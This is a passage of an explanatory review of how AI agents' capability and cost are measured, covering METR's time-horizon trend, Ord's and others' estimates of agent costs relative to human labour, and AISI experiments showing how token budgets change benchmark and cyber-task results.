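Most of the evidence so far comes from testing different models on the same questions. But agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor, have taken on longer and longer tasks. Longer tasks take more tokens, so the cost per task can rise even if models don't spend more on the same work. To account for this, researchers compare an agent's cost with what a person would charge for the same task.

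### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its chance of success:

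P(success) = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person takes on the task, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, as in Epoch AI's index. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is one half. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

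METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend:

| Period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

GPT-4o had a time horizon of about 6 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes, o3 two hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 five hours and 20 minutes. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, but that estimate is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the test suite had too few tasks hard enough for the model.

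*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and agents do worse on less tidy work. Faisal cites a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based on the companies' internal data, of horizons on real tasks at an 80% success rate. It gives about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while METR's chart would imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

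The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Estimates also depend on the statistical model. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its model that had inflated recent horizons more than earlier ones, and the correction lowered some by up to 20%.

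The time-horizon scale also has a range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI, and reasoning models arrived as horizons were passing through it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's horizon of 6 minutes is inside this range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes is beyond it, so the horizon probably overstates the improvement between them. This can't explain the later growth, because the horizon rose 5.3-fold on the harder part of the scale in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, a doubling every 3.7 months.

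### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

METR's headline figures show the best a model can do, regardless of cost. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, argues that costs may be rising too. He estimates that between GPT-2 and the models of late 2025, parameter counts grew 4,000-fold and the tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. If costs rise faster than horizons, agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable, and METR's chart shows "what is possible, but not what is practical."

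Ord could not simply divide METR's spending by the horizon, because METR runs each model until its performance levels off, and sometimes far beyond that point. He used a METR chart that plots the horizon H against the budget c allowed for each task. The chart counts any run that has not finished within the budget as a failure. The hourly cost is then

hourly cost = c / H(c)

This ratio falls while the horizon grows faster than the budget and is lowest where the two grow in proportion. Ord calls the budget at that point the sweet spot. He also marks a saturation point, where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. If that rate held, doubling the horizon would take about a thousand times the money. Ord acknowledges that the choice of 1% is arbitrary, but METR's headline results are closer to the saturation point than to the sweet spot.

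| | Hourly cost at a smaller budget | Hourly cost near the full horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

The human software engineers on the chart cost at best $120 an hour. At its full horizon, o3 would need about $525 for a task that a person could do for $180, and it would fail half the time. Across the models on the chart, those with longer horizons also had higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend is partly due to growth in spending that can't continue.

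Much of the pattern depends on o3 and GPT-5, whose costs METR only estimated, using those of the expensive o1. Ord notes this and suggests that their true costs could be several times lower. On a second METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars, the gap between OpenAI's models and the rest is smaller, but the link between horizon and token use remains. Ord also plotted hourly cost against horizon, not release date, so the charts can't directly show a rise over time.

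### Longer tasks and heavier spending

An agent can cost more to run because it is doing more work or because it is using more compute for the same amount of work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post by Greenblatt on Redwood Research's blog, separates the two. Since a person also charges twice as much for a task that takes twice as long, Greenblatt measures an agent's spending as a share of the human cost, and reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from raising that share.

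In an invented example, a person costs $100 an hour and a model completes one-hour tasks for $3. Its successors might extend the horizon at the same efficiency. Alternatively, a developer might get more out of the old model by paying for more inference, at eight times the compute for each doubling of the horizon, a rate Greenblatt considers plausible where answers are easy to check:

| Task length | Human cost | Agent, same efficiency | Agent, 8 times the compute per doubling |
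|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $3 (3%) | $3 (3%) |
| 2 hours | $200 | $6 (3%) | $24 (12%) |
| 4 hours | $400 | $12 (3%) | $192 (48%) |
| 8 hours | $800 | $24 (3%) | $1,536 (192%) |

In the first case, the agent's cost grows eightfold but stays the same relative to a person's, so the next model can repeat the gain. In the second, the agent costs more than a person by the third doubling, and the gain can't be repeated until costs fall.

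Greenblatt expects each model to start in the first regime and enter the second as it nears its limits, with better models staying in the first regime for longer tasks. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but that some advances, such as those behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably came from using far more compute relative to a person. His charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it. AISI has since measured part of this distinction, finding that the number of tokens a task needs grows with the time it takes a person.

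### Costs as a share of human cost

A 2026 analysis of METR's public data estimated the cost of each run by multiplying its token count by the model's price, then divided that by what a person would cost for the same task, based on METR's figures. For each model, it then took the median of this ratio across successful runs on tasks close to the model's own time horizon (0.79 to 1.29 times its length).

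Current leading models cost about 3% as much as a person, and this ratio has not risen as horizons have grown from minutes to hours. It is also well below 100% at the 80% horizon. Among the tasks a given model solves, longer ones cost somewhat less relative to a person, though this is probably because the model solves only the long tasks that happen to suit it.

The author also put a limit on spending. A task counts only if the agent completes it for less than a set fraction of the human cost, and the affordable horizon is the longest task for which

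P(success) × P(within the limit, given success) ≥ 50%

If an agent completes 70% of two-hour tasks and 80% of those successes are cheap enough, it completes 56% of the tasks affordably, so two hours is within its affordable horizon. The affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, or grew 12- to 16-fold a year, both with no cost limit and with limits ranging from a quarter to 1/32 of the human cost. At 80% reliability, it doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

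The result for the strictest limit is weaker than it looks because it covers only the cheapest models. That limit, 1/32 or 3.1%, is almost the same as the typical ratio. If half of a model's successes cost more than the limit, the model would have to succeed on every task to reach 50%. Such models drop out, so each trend line covers a different set of models. The strictest one still shows that some cheap model was always close behind the leaders, which is useful to a buyer with a small budget.

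### A spending limit is not a typical cost

The same author argues that Ord's method greatly overstates what agents cost. The budget on METR's chart is the most an agent may spend on any one task, but the horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths. Success on a few very long tasks raises the whole curve, and the budget has to cover the most expensive of those successes. Ord then divides that budget by the horizon, which is much shorter than the very long tasks.

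Suppose an agent spends $1 for each hour a person would need, and solves most one-hour tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and a few that take eight hours. With a spending limit of $2 per task, its successes on the eight-hour tasks count as failures and its measured horizon falls below two hours. Only a limit of $8 restores the full two-hour horizon. Dividing $8 by two hours gives $4 an hour, four times the rate the agent actually spent.

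For example, above a budget of $10 per task, the growth in GPT-5's horizon came mostly from tasks that take a person 4 to 16 hours. On tasks of one to two hours, GPT-5's median successful run cost $1.29, or around a dollar an hour, compared with Ord's $120. A version of Ord's method applied to the newer data and prices gave hourly costs of $5 to $59, which is 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs near each model's horizon. Even these inflated figures are less than half the human rate on Ord's chart. Because the error varies this much between models, it could also create or hide a trend.

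This criticism is convincing about the level of costs. Ord's figures show only how high a company would have to set its spending limit to get a model's full measured performance, and few runs would come near that limit.

The cost-ratio analysis has its own weaknesses. METR's data give only a total token count for most runs, so the author assumed an even split between tokens read and tokens written and used current prices from the reseller OpenRouter. Those prices can be wrong by a factor of two, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenRouter lists at twice what Anthropic charged. Overpricing an early model makes a later rise in the cost ratio harder to see. METR also ran different models in different agent programs, which can change how many tokens they use. The author thinks only a manyfold difference would alter the trend.

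Counting only successful runs matters more for the 3% figure. At the 50% horizon, an agent fails about as often as it succeeds, so if failures cost as much as successes, the cost per success doubles to 6% of the human cost. Failed runs are expensive for some models. When the author included them, the cost ratios for o1-preview, o1 and o3 rose noticeably and most others barely changed, but there was still no upward trend across models.

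METR's human times may also make agents look cheaper relative to people than they would be at a real company. The professionals it hires are new to each task, and someone who already knows the code would finish sooner. If an employee needs a third of the time, an agent's cost rises from 3% of the human cost to 9%. This affects every model, so it raises the ratio without changing the trend.

At such ratios, the cost of a failure is mostly that of paying a person to do the task. If an agent succeeds half the time, a company that tries it first, recognises its failures and gives those tasks to a person would spend about 3% of the all-human cost on the agent and 50% on the person. Halving the agent's bill would save 1.5% of the all-human cost, while raising its success rate from 50% to 60% would save 10%.

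### Where agents stop being worth the money

A time horizon counts each task as a success or a failure, which suits a program that either works or doesn't. METR proposed another measure in July 2026 for work with no natural end, such as making a program faster. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as a person given the same money. The agent is the better value until spending reaches that budget, after which the person is.

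METR estimated the cost of human labour in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time on eight graphics processors. Contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. From interviews with two leading contestants and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record, METR concluded that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human labour. At $150 an hour, that comes to about $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

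Six models then each had up to $10,000, including the cost of processors, to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR ran their programs again, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The results for the best two depend heavily on what human work is worth:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
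|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster. The middle estimate implies that it had reached 1.3% after spending $3,300, so the rest of its budget added only roughly 0.2 percentage points. A person could have achieved that last gain for about $500. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement, and described much of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs."

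This is weak evidence about inference compute in particular, because experiments on the processors made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs and the models' own tokens were a small part. METR thinks its setup was inefficient but that cheaper experiments would not have raised the maximum improvement much. The agents seem to have run out of useful things to try before they used up their budgets.

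In Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, a short draft by a METR researcher, this becomes a general claim: an agent can usually either do a task for less than a person or not do it at all, and few tasks lie in between. Cunningham draws an economic conclusion from it. Let V = f(E) be the value a company gets from spending E on agents. The company does best by spending until the last dollar returns exactly one dollar, so that f′(E) = 1. The elasticity of f, the percentage gain in value from 1% more spending, is then

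ε = f′(E) × E / V = E / V

If an agent's returns diminish so steeply that spending 1% more adds only 0.1% more value, a company will spend just 10 cents on it for every dollar of value it produces. Low spending on agents is therefore weak evidence that they do little.

Cunningham's draft leaves most of its evidence section blank, but METR's own results give the claim some support. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Paying for more attempts would help only with the last group. The speedrun results support the claim less clearly, because Opus 4.8 kept improving, though only slightly, past the point where a person was better value.

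### How much of the growth spending could explain

The horizon grew about 400-fold, or 8.6 doublings, from GPT-4o's 6 minutes to a 40-hour work week. The measured cost ratio did not rise over the same period, which leaves better models as the main explanation for the trend since 2024. If the ratio had risen from 3% to 100%, heavier spending could have accounted for a good part of the growth. That increase would account for about 2.5 doublings if each doubling took eight times the compute, which would raise the ratio fourfold each time, or about five if each took four times the compute.

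The trend has also lasted longer than one would expect if it depended on a temporary rise in spending. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, either because reinforcement learning would become expensive or because Ord was right about inference. The November figure of 3.6 months shows almost no slowing so far. In the predicted slowdown, the doubling time does not fully return to seven months until 2027, so the coming year will be a better test.

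Ord's account fits the first reasoning models better than later ones. o1-preview and o1 were expensive relative to people at the 80% horizon, and later models reached longer horizons without that extra cost. This matches the record on ARC-AGI, where the o3 preview's score was expensive to achieve but its successors matched it cheaply. It also doesn't contradict the results for short questions. The time an expert needs to answer a GPQA question hasn't changed, so when the cost of running the test grows about 12-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' coefficients imply, the ratio of model cost to human cost grows just as fast.

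Even if agents cost a constant fraction of what people cost, spending per task rises with the task's length. At 3% of a human rate of $120 an hour, a one-hour task costs $3.60 and a 40-hour task costs $144. If the horizon grows tenfold a year, so does the cost of a task at that horizon. A buyer limited to $3.60 per task could not go beyond one-hour tasks until the cost per hour of work fell, however capable the models became.

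## Comparing model generations at several token budgets

A fixed budget can distort the comparison between an older model and a newer one. Suppose that two models released a year apart get these scores on one benchmark (the figures are invented):

| Model | 1 million tokens per task | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30% | 36% | 38% |
| Newer | 28% | 48% | 68% |

The newer model scores 2 points below the older one with 1 million tokens per task, 12 points above it with 10 million and 30 points above it with 100 million. If evaluators gave the older model 1 million tokens and the newer one 100 million, a chart that ignored budgets would show a gain of 38 points, 8 more than if both models had 100 million. Comparing the models only at 1 million tokens would hide the newer model's gains at larger budgets.

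An evaluator has to run successive real models over the same range of token budgets to find out how they compare. The UK's AISI published several such experiments in 2026.

### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The benchmarks were FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) and the hard part of HealthBench (medical conversations).

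They added AISI's earlier cybersecurity data, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. One of the cyber tests is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where an agent must break into a system and find hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, is a single 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

Each run had a budget of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, counting both tokens read and tokens written. On the five main benchmarks, whenever the model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could also submit an answer and then try again, up to 999 times. In one condition the system told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other it only confirmed that the answer was saved. A run stopped early if the model kept submitting the same answer. Each model made five runs per task in each condition.

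If a run first reached its best score s after κ tokens, the researchers gave it this score at a budget of t tokens:

S(t) = s if t ≥ κ, and 0 otherwise

They then averaged over runs. This method gets a score for every smaller budget from one long run, which saves a lot of money. But the model wasn't told about the smaller budgets. In a note on measuring agents' ability, METR (2026) warns that cutting off a long run afterward is equivalent to a short run only if the agent would have worked the same way under the shorter limit.

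The curve also can't fall, because a right answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the condition without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench and none on SWE-Bench Pro.

### Where a larger budget helped

The researchers compared scores at their own limits with scores at the budgets that published evaluations typically use. The last column below divides each gain by the number of factors of ten between the two budgets:

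| Benchmark | Typical published budget | AISI's limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain per tenfold increase in token budget is nearly as large as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. Its total gain looks small only because its published budgets are already close to AISI's limit. In AISI's companion analysis, which starts from 1 million tokens instead, a tenfold increase raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

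On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, and raising the token budget another 600-fold added only a third of a point. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and help little where feedback is weak. Limits on the models' knowledge or an unreliable grader could also explain the HealthBench result.

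The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and by 8.3 points when they weren't. Someone with a new question and no answer key would get at most the smaller gain.

How an evaluator divides the budget also matters. Splitting the same total among ten separate runs, and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded, raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it added only 3 points. On all five benchmarks the newer models tended to gain less from the split, and the three newest did slightly worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. A comparison that uses many short attempts will therefore tend to make newer models' lead look smaller.

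### Gains in reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's curve can be higher because the model solves new tasks, solves the old ones more consistently, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimated these effects separately with regressions on individual tasks. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. Reliability is the share of runs that succeeded on such tasks, and efficiency is the number of tokens the model wrote to solve them. For a task of average difficulty, the estimated changes from the oldest model to the newest were:

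| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Tokens written per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |

These changes took about ten months on the five main benchmarks and a year on the cyber tasks. The researchers conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. That conclusion fits the FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam results well, but the token saving on the cyber tasks is too large to call minor. Even on the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the newest model used about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest.

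The division between reach and efficiency also depends on the token limit. Suppose an old model would need 60 million tokens for a task that a new one solves with 20 million. The improvement counts as reach under a limit of 50 million, but as efficiency under a limit of 60 million or more. Some of the gain in reach may therefore be a saving in tokens on tasks that the limit kept older models from finishing.

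Only the cyber tasks give strong evidence that newer models have steeper curves, as they do in the invented example. On those tasks, the rank correlation between a model's release date and the steepness of its curve was 0.94. The correlation was 0.6 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but with only six models, one at least that high would occur by chance about 7% of the time. On the other three benchmarks, it was 0.2 or less.

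On average, newer models also started solving tasks at smaller budgets, so their benchmark curves mostly moved up without crossing those of older models. But AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. With only a few runs per task, some of those reversals could be due to chance.

### The trend in cyber tasks at two budgets

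AISI tracks progress on its cyber tasks with a time horizon like METR's, but set at an 80% success rate rather than 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the doubling time at 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with a November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than both trends.

AISI made these estimates with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. An experiment with the security company Irregular, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), suggested that this was too low. When the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, agents solved about an additional 8% of AISI's tasks. Models released in November 2025 kept gaining at the larger budgets, while older ones gained less. Irregular found the same pattern when it let agents take up to 1,000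 turns.

The companion analysis then estimated horizons at both limits. For the current leading models, the 80% horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, a trend 60% steeper doubles it every 2.9 months. That is a 17-fold rise in a year instead of a 6-fold one. (The 4.7 months comes from a longer period, so this is only an illustration of how much the budget can matter.)

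Higher spending on newer models can't explain the steeper trend, because every model had the same token limit. Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite pattern on GPQA Diamond, where holding cost constant made progress look slower. Both results can be right, because newer models have more room to pull ahead on long tasks with large budgets. A typical run of the whole GPQA test cost about 8 cents in Gundlach's data on leading models, while a single attempt at one of AISI's cyber tasks cost about $10 on average with the 50-million-token limit.

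The 60% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the longest task in AISI's suite for these estimates takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. ITPro also quotes AISI saying that without the 2.5-million-token limit, "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate." AISI keeps the limit in its regular tracking partly so that results stay comparable.

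AISI's other example is also a reason for caution. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes at the small budget and 4 hours at the large one. The current leaders' horizons are 3 times as long at the small budget and 3.5 times as long at the large one. On a logarithmic scale, the increase at the large budget is only 14% bigger, so most of the 60% must come from older models in the fit.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

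A token limit affects long tasks first. AISI looked at 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one. This minimum grew roughly as a power of the time a person needs:

tokens ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore takes an agent 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The number of tokens per hour of human work stays level or falls as tasks get longer, which agrees with the evidence that agents' costs have not risen relative to people's. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Taken literally, this is a much steeper rise than the fitted power, since tokens increase about 1,000 times between a minute and an hour, while the task gets only 60 times longer.

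The relation covers only tasks that some agent has solved, and individual tasks vary widely around it. Still, it explains why low token budgets distort results most on long tasks. The Last Ones would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens. In MirrorCode, a test where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens.

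Raising the token limit 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the horizon about sevenfold. Under this power law, the horizon would have grown 20- to 70-fold if agents failed only because they ran out of tokens, so many of the longer tasks must have been too hard for the models at either budget.

### Reporting the whole curve

Noam Brown, one of the developers of o1, argues in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that a single benchmark number hides trends in both capability and safety. He wants evaluators to report performance as a curve against compute. He also wants developers to account for realistic use of large compute budgets in their preparedness frameworks, the rules they use to decide how to handle dangerous capabilities. AISI gives a hypothetical case in which a model succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens but 30% with 50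 million, which could take it past a risk threshold.

Current practice is far from this. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources on their benchmarks gave no token limit. Limits can also become outdated as models improve. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives the example of PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers. Human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The agents' shorter limit was perhaps reasonable in April 2025, when the best models' scores stopped improving after a few hours, but joelbkr expects 2026 models to make much better use of extra time.

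A curve is harder to use than a single number. METR describes one way to reduce it to a number without choosing a common budget, which is to put a value on the score and let each model spend whatever suits it best. If one percentage point is worth v dollars and the model spends x dollars per task, its adjusted score is

the highest value of s(x) − x/v

Suppose that tokens in the invented example cost $1 per million and that only the three budgets shown are available. For a buyer who values a point at $1, the older model does best with 1 million tokens, for an adjusted score of 29, and the newer one with 10 million, for 38. For a buyer who values a point at $10, the older model does best with 10 million tokens, for 35, and the newer one with 100 million, for 58. The year's progress is then 9 points for the first buyer and 23 for the second, so even this measure gives a rate of progress that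 depends on how much the work is worth.

The main practical objection is that evaluators can run few benchmarks at very large budgets. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, so each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) describes an evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks, at up to 50 million tokens per run, or almost 27 billion tokens for one model. At AISI's average of $10 per run, this would cost about $5,400, which a government institute can afford. But budgets of a billion tokens per task would cost far more, and many benchmarks don't have tasks hard enough to need them.

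Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using a statistical fit to 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, but they found it hard to predict which new tasks a model would solve. Short runs may therefore be enough to tell which model is better, but not how much it could do with a large budget.

### No test of the first reasoning models

All 12 models in McFadyen and colleagues' experiments are reasoning models, and the oldest, o3, dates from April 2025, so the experiments don't measure how the curve changed between GPT-4o and o1. Ruiloba Portilla's half-year curves cover that period but give only weak evidence about it. A direct test would run GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the first reasoning models with the same tools, summaries and repeated attempts, up to millions of tokens per task.
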